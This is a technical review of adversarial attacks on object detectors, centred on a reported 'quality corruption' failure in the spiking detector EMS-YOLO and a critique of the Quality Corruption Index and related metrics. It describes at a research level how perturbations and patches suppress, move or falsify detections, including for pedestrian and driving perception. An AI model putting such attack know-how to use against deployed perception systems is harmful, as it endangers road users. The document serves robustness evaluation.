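The detector's design may partly explain the difference. YOLOv3 confines the centre of each box to the grid cell that predicts it, and its largest cells are 32 pixels wide. An attacker can stretch or shrink the box, but can move its centre outside that cell only if a different cell produces the detection. SSD does not limit box centres in this way, which may be one reason Zhang and Wang's position attack did so much better.

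Zhang and Wang could change every pixel of each image, whereas a patch covers only part of the person. Their attack also reduced class accuracy, so moved boxes alone may not explain its mAP of zero.

When Cao and colleagues compared versions of their loss on YOLOv3, an IoU-only objective again brought no benefit, but multiplying the IoU by the confidence scores improved the attack. However, the IoU-only version picked its candidates at random, while the others picked those with the highest scores. Many random candidates would never reach the final output, so moving them achieves little. The comparison shows that an attack needs the scores to find the boxes that matter, but it is less clear that those boxes would resist being moved once found.

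Other patches have moved boxes further. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) counts an attack as successful if no box of the correct class overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. It shows seven patches tested on one photograph of a person with Mask R-CNN. Five left a "person" box with an IoU between 0.44 and 0.50, down from 0.95. The other two removed the person from the output, which also counted as success. A reported success rate for "localisation attacks" can therefore include suppressed objects, which would lower the detection count.

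The five displaced boxes were just below the threshold. If they had moved only sideways, the shift would have been 33 to 39% of their width, so a large part of each box would still have covered the person. In the same tests, a position attack needed a larger patch than a class attack.

*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) also treats attacking class labels and attacking box positions as separate tasks. Its attack changes pixels along an object's outline, and has one version that lowers the confidence in the class and another that lowers the IoU. The IoU version moved boxes further from the ground truth than other attacks did on all nine detectors tested. This shows that the choice of pixels matters, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the object kept its label or how many boxes remained.

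ShiftAttack (2024) instead promotes poorly fitting candidate boxes over better ones. In principle, the attacker does not have to move any box, because the detector already produces badly placed candidates, which NMS normally removes.

Suppose an object 100 pixels square has two candidate boxes, one 10 pixels too far to the right and the other 40 pixels too far. Their IoUs with the object are 0.82 and 0.43. Normally the better box has the higher score, and NMS deletes the other as a duplicate. If an attack reverses the order of the scores, NMS keeps the worse box instead. The count is still one, but the object no longer has a correct box.

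This depends on the NMS setting. The two candidates overlap with an IoU of 0.54, so NMS deletes the correct one at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps both at Kang and Baek's threshold of 0.65. Keeping both raises the count to two, unless the attack also pushes the correct box below the confidence threshold. Cao and colleagues describe a similar effect from patches that only lower confidence. The best-fitting boxes lose their high scores, and boxes with a lower IoU and moderate confidence can take their place.

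### Position errors on surviving detections

Most of these tests measure position through mAP or a fixed IoU threshold. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how badly the boxes fit objects that the detector still identifies correctly. LiDAR sensors measure distances with laser pulses and return a cloud of points in space. Detectors that use this data predict 3D boxes, with a depth and a heading as well as a position and size.

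The team tested four detectors with five attacks. Three of the attacks add, remove or shift points to try to lower a score that combines class probability with IoU. A fourth disrupts the detector's internal features, and the fifth is a black-box attack that had little effect. For the detections that survived the attacks on nuScenes, a driving dataset, the team measured errors in the box's size (scale), direction (rotation) and position (translation).

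Rotation was the most sensitive to attack. When the attack removed points, the detector FocalFormer3D made comparatively few wrong predictions, but its remaining boxes were badly misaligned. The feature attack had the opposite effect on FocalFormer3D and CenterPoint. On nuScenes, it cut CenterPoint's average precision for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 41.9%, compared with 19.4% for a third detector, PillarNeSt, but CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D placed their remaining boxes more accurately. The detector that loses the most mAP therefore does not necessarily have the least accurate remaining boxes.

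Selection may explain some of this, because an attack that removes the difficult objects leaves the easy ones, which probably had better boxes anyway. Comparing each surviving box with the box for the same object before the attack would help to separate this selection effect from the attack's effect on box position. Chandorkar and colleagues also found that the attacks mostly erased objects, although the three that alter points were designed to target localisation. Position error among the surviving boxes can therefore be low even when the count falls a lot.

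These results do not apply directly to cameras. LiDAR attacks change points in space rather than pixel colours. Ordinary image detection also has no equivalent of heading error, the most sensitive error in the LiDAR tests, because its boxes have no heading.

### How far class and position can be damaged separately

The evidence that attacks can change labels without moving boxes is fairly strong. In the mislabelling attack by Chow and colleagues, nearly every object kept a well-placed box but had a wrong label. However, that attack's objective included the original boxes, so moving or deleting them would have worked against it. A plain class attack only raises the classification loss, so nothing in its objective keeps the boxes in place.

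A position attack could use the same idea by holding the labels and confidences fixed while it moves the boxes. The tests above do not show how well this would work, because none reports the number of detections, the class accuracy and the fit of the final boxes together. Separate scores for position and class, such as AP_loc and CSR, would make the results of such a test easier to interpret.

The models are also old. The clearest comparison of the two attacks uses SSD, and RobustDet is built on it, but newer designs have largely replaced both SSD and EfficientDet. Each attack should still damage both tasks wherever classes and boxes depend on shared features, as they do in most current detectors. The exact scores and the ranking of the two attacks may not carry over. Promoting bad candidates may also work differently on detectors without NMS, such as DETR.

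## Quality corruption: accuracy lost while the count holds

In April 2026, Kang and Baek reported that an attack on EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network, removed 92% of the detector's accuracy but only 29% of its detections. They use the term "quality corruption" for this collapse in accuracy while most of the detection count remains. This happened even though the attack only lowers the detector's confidence, which should make detections disappear, and does nothing to preserve the count.

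The result held up in repeated attacks, but its meaning is less clear because the effect almost disappears when the attack runs longer.

### How a spiking detector works

The units of a spiking neural network (SNN) send each other only a 1 (a spike) or a 0 at each time step, whereas those of an ordinary artificial neural network (ANN) send numbers such as 0.37. Each SNN unit keeps a running total called the membrane potential, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At every step, part of the total leaks away and the unit adds its new input. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit fires a spike and the total resets to zero. Spikes take little energy to process, especially on neuromorphic chips, which are designed for them.

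*Deep Directly-Trained Spiking Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Su, Chou et al., 2023) introduced EMS-YOLO, whose units have a threshold of 0.5 and keep a quarter of their potential from one step to the next. A unit that receives an input of 0.40 at every step has a potential of 0.40 after the first step and 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.50 after the second, so it fires at the second step and again at the fourth. With an input of 0.39, it fires only once in four steps, at the third. With 0.38, it fires once, at the fourth.

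The output therefore changes in jumps. Lowering the input from 0.40 to 0.39 cuts the number of spikes from two to one, but lowering it again to 0.38 only delays the remaining spike. This is a problem for PGD, which uses the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the loss. The true slope of the spike function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

Training has the same problem, and the usual solution is a surrogate gradient, an artificial slope that replaces the true one. EMS-YOLO uses a rectangular surrogate gradient, which is constant when the potential is within a certain distance of the threshold and zero beyond that. An attacker who uses this gradient is relying on an approximation of how the detector responds.

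EMS-YOLO's first layer receives ordinary pixel values, and the model calculates boxes from the last membrane potentials of its final units, so its input and output don't use spikes. The 34-layer version runs for four time steps and reached an mAP@50 of 0.501 on COCO, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary network that Su and colleagues built with the same structure.

### The count under attack

Kang and Baek compared four spiking detectors, including SpikeYOLO, SpikingYOLOX and EMS-YOLO, with three ordinary ones: YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv8s and YOLOX-S. They tested on 1,000 COCO photographs, and their main attack was the ten-step PGD described earlier, which minimises the sum of the detector's confidences.

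They measure the fall in the count as the detection rate reduction (DRR):

DRR = (clean count − attacked count) / clean count × 100%.

The Quality Corruption Index (QCI) is the percentage loss of mAP minus the DRR. It is positive when accuracy falls by more than the detection count does.

| Detector | Budget (epsilon) | DRR | Loss of mAP@50 | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
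| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |

At the largest budget, EMS-YOLO's mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but it still returned 71 boxes for every 100 it returned on the clean images. YOLOv3-tiny returned about one box for every 250 on the clean images. Kang and Baek repeated the attack on EMS-YOLO in two runs during their defence tests and measured DRRs of 31.5% and 24%, so the low DRR is repeatable.

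No other detector's accuracy collapsed while its count held. This includes the other three spiking detectors, which the team attacked at three budgets under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 limit, for 18 combinations in all. The team also compressed YOLOv3-tiny by storing its numbers in 8 or 4 bits and by deleting up to 70% of its connections, but its QCI stayed negative. Neither spikes alone nor coarse arithmetic alone seems enough to cause quality corruption.

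The ordinary detectors' loss of confidence and boxes is less informative than it looks, because the attack was meant to cause it. EMS-YOLO's result is surprising because most of its boxes remained.

### Are the remaining boxes the original ones?

Kang and Baek write that EMS-YOLO "retains" more than 70% of its detections, which suggests that the original boxes remained but became inaccurate. DRR can't show this because it measures only the net change in the number of boxes. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on clean images. The DRR would be 29% if an attack deleted 29 of them and made the other 71 inaccurate, but also if it deleted all 100 and produced 71 new ones on empty background.

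Several of the paper's results suggest that many of the boxes are new. In its example image, the five boxes are on empty parts of the scene. This looks like case D in the earlier table, where five false boxes replace the five real ones.

The count also rises as the attack gets stronger. For every 100 detections on clean images, EMS-YOLO returns about 28 at a budget of 4/255 and 71 at 8/255. Either the larger budget created extra boxes, or the attack became worse at removing the original ones.

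The scores for individual images are better evidence. At the same settings, they range from −254 to above +1,300. An image cannot lose more than 100% of its mAP, so a QCI above 1,300 requires a DRR below −1,200%, which means the detector returned more than 13 times as many boxes as it did on the clean image. At least some of the images therefore had many false detections.

A few such images can hide suppression in all the others if the evaluator adds up the boxes across the whole test set. Suppose a hypothetical test set has 100 images with five detections each, and an attack leaves 96 of them with one detection but raises the other four to 65 each. The total falls from 500 to 356, a DRR of 29%. This matches the DRR of EMS-YOLO, even though 96% of the images lost most of their boxes.

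Kang and Baek also found that the boxes in attacked images are smaller, have lower confidence and cover fewer classes. These could be new boxes, or original boxes that shrank and changed class. Counting how many of them still overlap a box from the clean image would roughly show how many original boxes the detector retained.

### What happens with more steps

New boxes run counter to the aim of an attack that lowers confidence, so the simplest explanation is that ten steps were too few to complete the attack.

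Kang and Baek ran longer attacks at the same budget, and the QCI fell from +63.0 after 10 steps of PGD to +5.6 after 100. With Auto-PGD (APGD), a version that shortens its steps when progress slows, the QCI was +0.4 after 100 steps.

APGD reduced EMS-YOLO's mAP by 89.4%, to 0.056. Since the QCI was +0.4, the DRR must have been about 89%, meaning that EMS-YOLO kept about 11 of every 100 detections under this longer attack, compared with 71 under the short one.

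Kang and Baek put the boundary between quality corruption and suppression at a QCI of zero, so they say that APGD reaches the boundary without crossing it. But a detector that has lost 89% of its boxes has clearly suffered suppression. They also say that quality corruption persists in EMS-YOLO after 100 steps of PGD, where the QCI is +5.6, yet they describe SpikeYOLO's score of +5.5 as a leftover imbalance in what is mainly suppression. It is hard to see why only one of two almost identical scores should count as quality corruption.

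The rise in the count between 4/255 and 8/255 also suggests that the attack was unfinished. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an ideal attack could always push the summed confidence at least as low with the larger budget. The count could still rise, because the sum includes many weak candidates that are never counted, but an ideal attack would be unlikely to leave two and a half times as many detections. Each step is also twice as large at 8/255, and larger steps may work badly when the output changes in jumps.

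Other work on spiking networks supports this reading. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked spiking image classifiers, most of which had been adversarially trained. PGD and APGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, and success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000. The team also compared ways of estimating the gradient over 100 steps. Two methods did worse than the basic one, although their original papers had ranked them above it. Those papers had used only ten steps, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the two methods merely raised the loss faster at the start.

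They explain this by a trade-off in the surrogate gradient. A narrow, sharp slope resembles a real spike more closely but gives almost no signal for units whose potential is far from the threshold, while a wide, flat slope gives a less accurate signal for more units. Wang and colleagues adjust the sharpness for each unit and time step during the attack, based on how far that unit's potential has typically been from the threshold.

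A spiking network can seem to resist an attack because the attack was poorly optimised. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with one type of spiking unit, APGD with the basic surrogate fooled the model 78.5% of the time at a budget of 8/255. The new surrogate and a new way of choosing steps together raised this to 98.6%.

These models classify small images, and adversarial training makes models harder to attack, so the number of steps needed may be different for EMS-YOLO. But Kang and Baek's results show the same thing on the detector, where the boxes mostly disappear when the attack continues.

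### Is the short attack more dangerous?

Kang and Baek instead argue from the step counts that the weaker attack produces the more dangerous failure, so a safety test that runs only the strongest attack would miss the worst case. They describe the ten-step result as the least detectable and the most damaging.

The first half of this claim is well supported, at least for a monitor that only counts boxes. A DRR of 29% is far below 89%, and repeat runs gave 24% and 31.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

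Ten-step PGD left an mAP of 0.042 and APGD left 0.056, but we can't conclude from this difference of 0.014 that ten-step PGD does more damage to accuracy. Kang and Baek report that the mAP on clean images varies by up to 0.03 from run to run, and their adversarial training experiment starts from a clean mAP of 0.59, compared with 0.528 in the main test. We can conclude only that both attacks destroy nearly all of the accuracy.

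Quality corruption would still be harmful if it came from unfinished optimisation. A real attacker might stop after ten steps, to save time or because the detector is already useless, and leave the operator with a plausible number of wrong boxes. Whether the optimisation was unfinished matters more for the claim about spiking hardware. If quality corruption is a stage that attacks pass through on the way to suppression, it may appear on any detector that is slow to attack, spiking or not.

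One could test this by recording the count and the mAP after every step, on ordinary detectors as well as EMS-YOLO. If YOLOv3-tiny briefly showed many false boxes after one or two steps, the difference between the detectors would be mostly one of speed. If it never did, Kang and Baek's interpretation would look stronger.

### Kang and Baek's defence of the result

Some models seem robust only because their gradients mislead the attacker, a problem known as obfuscated gradients or gradient masking. Kang and Baek anticipate the objection that EMS-YOLO is one of these models and give three reasons to think it is not.

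Kang and Baek describe perturbations transferred to or from EMS-YOLO as inert. The direct attack had a QCI of +63.0, compared with −13 or lower for perturbations computed on other models and applied to EMS-YOLO, and about 0 for those computed on EMS-YOLO and applied to other models. This is evidence against obfuscated gradients, which often make a perturbation computed on another model more harmful than one computed on the target itself.

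Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found in *Attacking the Spike* that adversarial images generally transfer badly between spiking and ordinary classifiers. Poor transfer is therefore to be expected, and is weak evidence about the quality of EMS-YOLO's gradients. "Inert" may also be too strong, because a QCI of −13 means that the DRR was 13 points higher than the loss of mAP. Unless the perturbation improved accuracy, EMS-YOLO lost at least 13% of its detections.

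Their second reason comes from an attack they designed for the purpose, the Focused Membrane Probe. It starts with the usual PGD loss and subtracts a term for how much the perturbation changes the membrane potentials:

probe loss = detection loss − λ × average squared change in membrane potential.

The average covers every spiking layer. The attack minimises the whole expression, so it tries to lower the confidences and disturb the membrane potentials at the same time. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary PGD. With λ at 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, the attack removed 94.4% of EMS-YOLO's mAP, compared with 92.0% for PGD. On the other three spiking detectors, its results differed from PGD's by no more than half a percentage point.

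Kang and Baek take the close match on EMS-YOLO as a sign that PGD already exploits the membrane potentials. They also argue that a probe could not affect one detector selectively if that detector's gradients carried no information.

The match is weak evidence for the first claim. The probe includes the whole PGD loss, so the two attacks would give similar results even if the extra term did nothing. The gain of 2.4 points corresponds to about 0.013 mAP, again less than the variation between clean runs. The term might also have had little effect on the other detectors because PGD had already removed most of their accuracy. A probe that used only the membrane term would be more convincing, especially if it produced the same mixture of lost accuracy and remaining boxes.

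The third reason is that the DRR rises steadily from ten-step PGD to 100-step APGD. This is good evidence that the gradients are informative, because an attacker following useless gradients would be unlikely to make such progress. But it also suggests that ten steps were too few.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) distinguishes failures that come from the loss, such as obfuscated gradients, from failures in how the attack searches for a perturbation. Kang and Baek's reply is mostly about the first kind. Even if EMS-YOLO's gradients are usable, ten steps could be too few for the attack to converge.

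The same work found that many attack implementations return the last image, even when an earlier one was better. One of the earlier steps in the ten-step attack on EMS-YOLO may have reduced the summed confidence more than the final step did, which would be worth checking.

The choice of surrogate gradient is a related worry. Xu and colleagues ran APGD on a spiking CIFAR-10 classifier and changed only the surrogate, which left the network's predictions unchanged. At a budget just under 8/255, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with an arctangent surrogate, 75.1% with a rectangular one like EMS-YOLO's, and 17.4% with a fast sigmoid. Kang and Baek say their controls rule out the type of surrogate as the cause of quality corruption. Even so, an attack with a better surrogate might remove the boxes in fewer steps, and its effect on the count would be worth measuring.

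### Does the spiking hardware design cause it?

Kang and Baek describe their result as evidence that failures can depend on the "substrate", the kind of computation a network runs on. Only one of their four spiking networks is affected, so they don't claim that all spiking networks are. EMS-YOLO is the only one of the four that meets all three constraints they list for running on a neuromorphic chip. Later spiking detectors became more accurate by relaxing at least one of these constraints.

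They say that their controls exclude four other explanations: changes over time inside the network, its architecture and input encoding, the type of surrogate gradient, and gradient artefacts. This leaves the combination of the three constraints as the only candidate among those they tested. They add that they cannot tell from one model whether the combination causes the failure or merely coincides with it.

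That caution is justified because EMS-YOLO also differs from the other detectors in its layers, its trained weights and the way it computes boxes. Any of these might cause the effect, alone or together with the constraints. The effect might even be specific to one set of weights and disappear if the same design were retrained.

Kang and Baek say they tested only one such model because no other published detector meets all three constraints. But researchers could still compare different versions of EMS-YOLO. Su and colleagues built it with 10, 18 and 34 layers and ran the smallest version for one to seven time steps. If quality corruption appeared in all of these versions, and again after retraining, it would be less likely to be an accident of one model.

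A non-spiking network with the same structure as EMS-YOLO would be a closer control than YOLOv3-tiny. It is about as accurate as EMS-YOLO, whereas Su and colleagues list a small non-spiking YOLO at 0.262 mAP@50 on COCO. If an attack removed all detections from the non-spiking version but not from the spiking one, it would be much more likely that the spikes explain why the count holds.

A third comparison could relax the constraint that EMS-YOLO's building blocks be fully spiking. Su and colleagues replaced these blocks with two earlier designs that use some non-spiking operations, and tested all three versions on Gen1, a set of recordings of cars and pedestrians from an event camera, which registers changes in light rather than full pictures. The earlier designs scored 0.560 and 0.561 mAP@50, and the fully spiking blocks scored 0.565. Because their accuracy is nearly equal, attacking all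 three versions would show whether fully spiking blocks affect robustness.

For now, EMS-YOLO is a counterexample to the claim that an untargeted attack on a detector always suppresses its detections, even if a longer attack would have removed the boxes. One case can't show that spiking hardware causes the failure, or how common the failure is.

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest later work, *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026), is by a different Baek and studies a backdoor attack on spiking detectors that use event cameras. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden weakness in a model and later activates it with a trigger, whereas the quality corruption in EMS-YOLO came from faint pixel changes.

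## What the Quality Corruption Index measures and misses

A large Quality Corruption Index (QCI) shows a gap between lost accuracy and lost boxes that neither percentage shows alone. But very different failures can have the same QCI, and the detector still finds every object in the highest-scoring of the six cases described earlier.

### The calculation

The two formulas are

DRR = (1 − attacked count / clean count) × 100

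QCI = (1 − attacked mAP / clean mAP) × 100 − DRR.

At a budget of 8/255, EMS-YOLO loses 92.0% of its mAP and has a DRR of 29.0%, so its QCI is 92.0 − 29.0 = 63.0.

The two 100s cancel, which gives a simpler version:

QCI = count left (%) − mAP left (%).

For EMS-YOLO, this is 71.0 − 8.0 = 63.0. "Count left" is the attacked count as a percentage of the clean count, so it includes any new boxes and can exceed 100.

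A QCI near zero means that the count and the accuracy fell in the same proportion. An attack that deletes half of a detector's correct boxes at random roughly halves both. But an attack that does nothing also scores zero (100 − 100), and so does one that removes every box (0 − 0). Kang and Baek report a QCI of about zero for perturbations transferred from EMS-YOLO to other models, but that score alone doesn't show whether the perturbations were harmless or severely damaging.

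A positive QCI means accuracy fell by more than the count, and a negative one means the reverse. EMS-YOLO's QCI was −16.3 at a budget of 2/255, possibly because some of the lost boxes were wrong before the attack, so losing them lowered the count without reducing accuracy.

Kang and Baek don't set a QCI above which a failure counts as quality corruption. They tested only one detector that meets their three hardware constraints, so any cut-off would be fitted to a single data point. They look for a high QCI together with a low DRR, and the second condition matters because a detector can have a clearly positive QCI after losing most of its boxes. That happened to EMS-YOLO under two of three further attacks, which the table lists below the original one:

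| Attack | Count left | mAP left | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 71.0% | 8.0% | +63.0 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 10 | 10.4% | 12.9% | −2.5 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 30 | 38.0% | 3.6% | +34.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 30.9% | 12.0% | +18.9 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss is an alternative attack objective based on the margin between a model's raw scores. Kang and Baek treat the ℓ2 and Carlini–Wagner results as further examples of the same failure. The QCI rises with the budget in both, but EMS-YOLO lost more than 60% of its boxes in each of the two positive cases, which fits poorly with their description of a failure that preserves the detection count.

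The table also shows that once an attack has destroyed nearly all the accuracy, the QCI reflects little more than the number of detections left, so it adds almost nothing to the DRR.

### Where the index helps

The index is most useful when detectors have similar accuracy losses, because it can show differences in how they failed that mAP alone does not. Ten-step PGD removed 92.0% of EMS-YOLO's mAP and 91.1% of SpikeYOLO's. EMS-YOLO lost 29.0% of its boxes, giving a QCI of +63.0, while SpikeYOLO lost 85.6%, giving a QCI of +5.5.

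The DRR can mislead in the other direction, since a reader who saw only EMS-YOLO's 29.0% might take it for a fairly robust detector. Some researchers still judge attacks by lost detections alone. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) defines success as the share of attacked frames in which every pedestrian detection disappears. That definition suits an attack designed to remove pedestrians, but under it a frame full of misplaced "person" boxes would count as a failed attack.

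The result for EMS-YOLO also doesn't depend on the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. When Kang and Baek averaged mAP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the QCI was +64.2, almost the same as at 0.5.

### QCI in the six cases

Suppose that every image in a dataset behaves like the earlier example with five objects. The six attacks then have these scores:

| Case | What happens to the boxes | DRR | Loss of mAP | QCI |
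|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five vanish | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | All five have wrong labels | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| C | All five move off their objects | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| D | Five false boxes replace them | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| E | Each splits into two fragments | −100% | 100% | 200 |
| F | All five stay and 20 false boxes join them | −400% | 0% | 400 |

Cases B, C and D have the same score even though their errors have different consequences. A car that brakes for any obstacle in its path would still brake in case B, where the boxes are in the right places. In case D it would react to empty road and miss the real objects.

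Case F scores highest because the count rises from 5 to 25, which makes the DRR −400%, and subtracting a negative number adds to the QCI. The range of 0 to 100 that Kang and Baek give for both parts of the index only holds when an attack doesn't add boxes overall. The QCI has no fixed upper limit, and it can't fall below −100 unless the attack improves the detector's accuracy.

An attack could therefore produce EMS-YOLO's score of +63 without harming accuracy, by adding 63 low-scoring false boxes for every 100 original ones.

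The false boxes in case F do not lower mAP because they score below all the other predictions. According to a footnote in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023), such predictions can never lower AP, no matter how many are wrong. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten predictions, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false prediction has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest. Removing the false prediction would also give an AP of 0.90.

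The same thing happens on ordinary test images. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) added duplicate boxes to correct detections on COCO, with 100% confidence for the originals and 90% for the duplicates, and the mAP was still perfect. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) also complained about this in *YOLOv3*, where they drew very different outputs from two hypothetical detectors that both get a perfect mAP.

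The Phantom Sponges attack, which floods NMS with false boxes, comes fairly close to case F. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) report that YOLO still detected 77% of the original objects under their preferred version of the attack. The attacker has to trade adding false boxes against preserving the original ones. With all the weight on adding boxes, 19,200 candidates reached NMS, but only 18% of the original objects were still detected. Moving some of the weight to preserving the original boxes reduced the candidates to 13,800 and raised the share of original objects detected to 56%.

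These candidate numbers can't be used to calculate the DRR, which uses the boxes left after NMS. But if many of the false boxes remain after NMS, even the version of the attack that keeps most of the real objects would have a very high QCI.

### The count and mAP use different boxes

The detection count includes only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25, whereas mAP includes boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001. This mismatch alone can produce a large QCI.

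Suppose an attack multiplies every confidence by 0.2. Even a box with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.2, so no box reaches 0.25 and the DRR is 100%. But mAP hardly changes, because the boxes stay in the same order and the only ones that drop out of the calculation started below 0.005, at the very end of the ranking. The QCI is therefore close to 0 − 100 = −100.

A small rise in confidence has the opposite effect. In the Ultralytics bus photograph, two extra boxes score between 0.1 and 0.25. An attack that lifted both above 0.25 without changing the order would raise the count from five to seven. If the same happened in every image, the DRR would be −40% and the QCI +40, with no change in mAP.

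Real attacks rarely change all scores so evenly. AP ranks the boxes from every image in one list, so if confidence falls further in some images than in others, the order changes and so does mAP. Still, the mismatch may explain part of EMS-YOLO's −16.3 at the smallest budget. Some correct boxes could have fallen below 0.25 confidence, so they no longer count as detections but still contribute to mAP.

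AP is insensitive to the size of the confidence scores, a known weakness that *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that AP also gives no guidance on where to set the confidence threshold, although a working detector usually needs one. It describes a real-time system that uses a threshold of 0.8, and Chow and colleagues give 0.70 as the default for their Faster R-CNN.

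The choice of confidence threshold could matter for EMS-YOLO. Its boxes have lower confidence on attacked images than on clean ones, so a stricter threshold would probably remove a larger share of the boxes on attacked images and reduce the QCI. Kang and Baek include a threshold analysis in their supplement, but their main scores all use a threshold of 0.25.

Researchers could remove the mismatch by computing a second mAP from only the boxes with confidence above 0.25. In the example where every confidence shrinks to a fifth of its value, this mAP would fall to zero along with the count, and the QCI would be zero. The usual mAP would still be worth reporting, because it shows that the detector's ranking is intact and that a lower threshold would recover the correct boxes.

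The two measures also weight classes differently, because the detection count adds up boxes of all classes while mAP gives every class equal weight. Suppose that 30% of a detector's boxes on COCO are people, and an attack hides every person and nothing else. The DRR is 30%. COCO has 80 classes, so losing one lowers mAP by about 1.25% if the detector is about as accurate on people as on other classes. The QCI is then about −29, even though the attack only removed correct boxes.

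The reverse can happen when an attack fabricates boxes of a single class, as Phantom Sponges does with cars. Many false car boxes can ruin the AP for only the "car" class, while each box adds to the detection count.

### Scores for single images

Kang and Baek also calculate a QCI for individual images. They consider mAP undefined on a single image and replace it with precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

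image QCI = (1 − attacked precision / clean precision) × 100 − image DRR.

Kang and Baek applied the index to the 980 images on which EMS-YOLO had returned at least one box before the attack. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the scores ranged from −254 to about +1,300, with a median of 33. They describe the 88% of images with positive scores as dominated by corruption and the other 12% as dominated by suppression.

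The median is well below the +63.0 for the whole dataset, although the two aren't strictly comparable. If an image has no correct boxes left, its QCI equals the percentage of its box count that remains, so a score of 33 means it has lost two-thirds of its boxes. If some boxes are still correct, the same score means it has kept more than a third of its count. The count on a typical image may therefore fall by much more than the overall figure of 29.0% suggests.

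Small counts produce many of the extreme scores. An image that starts with one correct box reaches +1,300 if the attack replaces it with 13 false ones, whereas an image that starts with 20 correct boxes would need 260 false ones. Kang and Baek conclude from the wide range of scores that no fixed threshold could handle quality corruption, but part of that range comes from small starting counts. A monitor on the road also couldn't calculate an image's QCI, because precision requires ground truth.

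More seriously, precision ignores missed objects. Suppose a detector returns five correct boxes and an attack removes four of them. The remaining box is still correct, so precision stays at 100% while the count falls by 80%, and the image QCI is −80. The dataset version would give 0, because mAP would also fall by 80%. A score of 0 therefore means different things in the two versions.

A strongly negative score can even come from an improvement. If a detector returns one correct box and two false ones, its precision is 1/3. An attack that removes the two false boxes raises precision to 1, which is a "loss" of −200%. The DRR is 67%, so the image QCI is −267. Under Kang and Baek's classification, this image would count as dominated by suppression, although the attack removed only false boxes.

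When an attack removes every box from an image, precision is zero divided by zero. Treating it as 0 gives the image a QCI of 0. Treating it as 1, because there are no false positives, gives a QCI of −100 if clean precision was also 1. Leaving such images out would discard the clearest cases of suppression. The choice affects the median QCI and the shares of images with positive and negative scores, so evaluators need to state it.

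Requiring at least one box on the clean image prevents a division by zero in the DRR, but not in the precision term. If all the clean boxes are wrong, clean precision is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Average precision (AP) would avoid some of these problems. Redmon and Farhadi suggested in 2018 calculating AP for each image and averaging the results. This is possible for any image with at least one annotated object, if the evaluator uses only the classes present or pools all classes. AP is zero when no boxes are left and 0.2 when one correct box out of five is left, so in the second case the QCI would be 0, as in the dataset version. The scores would be coarse for images with only one or two objects, and false boxes that rank last would again not lower AP.

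### What to report with the index

The two percentages behind a QCI should always accompany it, since a score of +63 could mean a collapse in accuracy or a harmless-looking surplus of boxes. The raw total and the median count per image would also help to show whether many false boxes in a few images are hiding heavy losses in the rest.

Papers should also report the confidence, NMS and IoU thresholds beside the score. Plotting the count over a range of confidence thresholds, as Chow and colleagues did, would be better still. If an attack had only lowered the confidence scores, the curve would shift towards lower thresholds, where the missing boxes would reappear.

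None of this separates cases B, C and D. For that, evaluators need to divide the boxes that remain after the attack into four groups:

| Case | Correct | Misplaced | Mislabelled | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Researchers can produce this breakdown from the boxes and annotations they already use to calculate mAP, without new attack experiments. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) comes close. Alongside mAP, it reports separate rates for objects that disappear, boxes that match no object, boxes with the wrong class and objects that the detector still finds, all at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

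It has no group for misplaced boxes, though. It requires an IoU of 0.5 for a match, so a box shifted halfway off a person counts as both a disappearance and a hallucination, and cases C and D would still look the same.

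## Measures that separate missing, misplaced and mislabelled detections

Several published measures already separate some of the cases that the QCI does not. Some score position and class separately, some track one kind of failure, and others count boxes or measure their overlap with the original boxes. Most of them cannot tell at least two of the six cases apart, but some pairs of measures separate the cases much better.

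### Separate scores for position and class

Winter and colleagues propose two scores to report alongside mAP, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

The first, AP_loc, works like mAP except that it merges all object classes into one, so a well-placed box on a dog counts as correct even if its label is "cat".

The second is the classification success ratio (CSR):

CSR = objects detected with the correct class / all ground-truth objects.

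For each real object, the evaluator takes the highest-confidence detection whose IoU with the object exceeds the threshold and checks its label.

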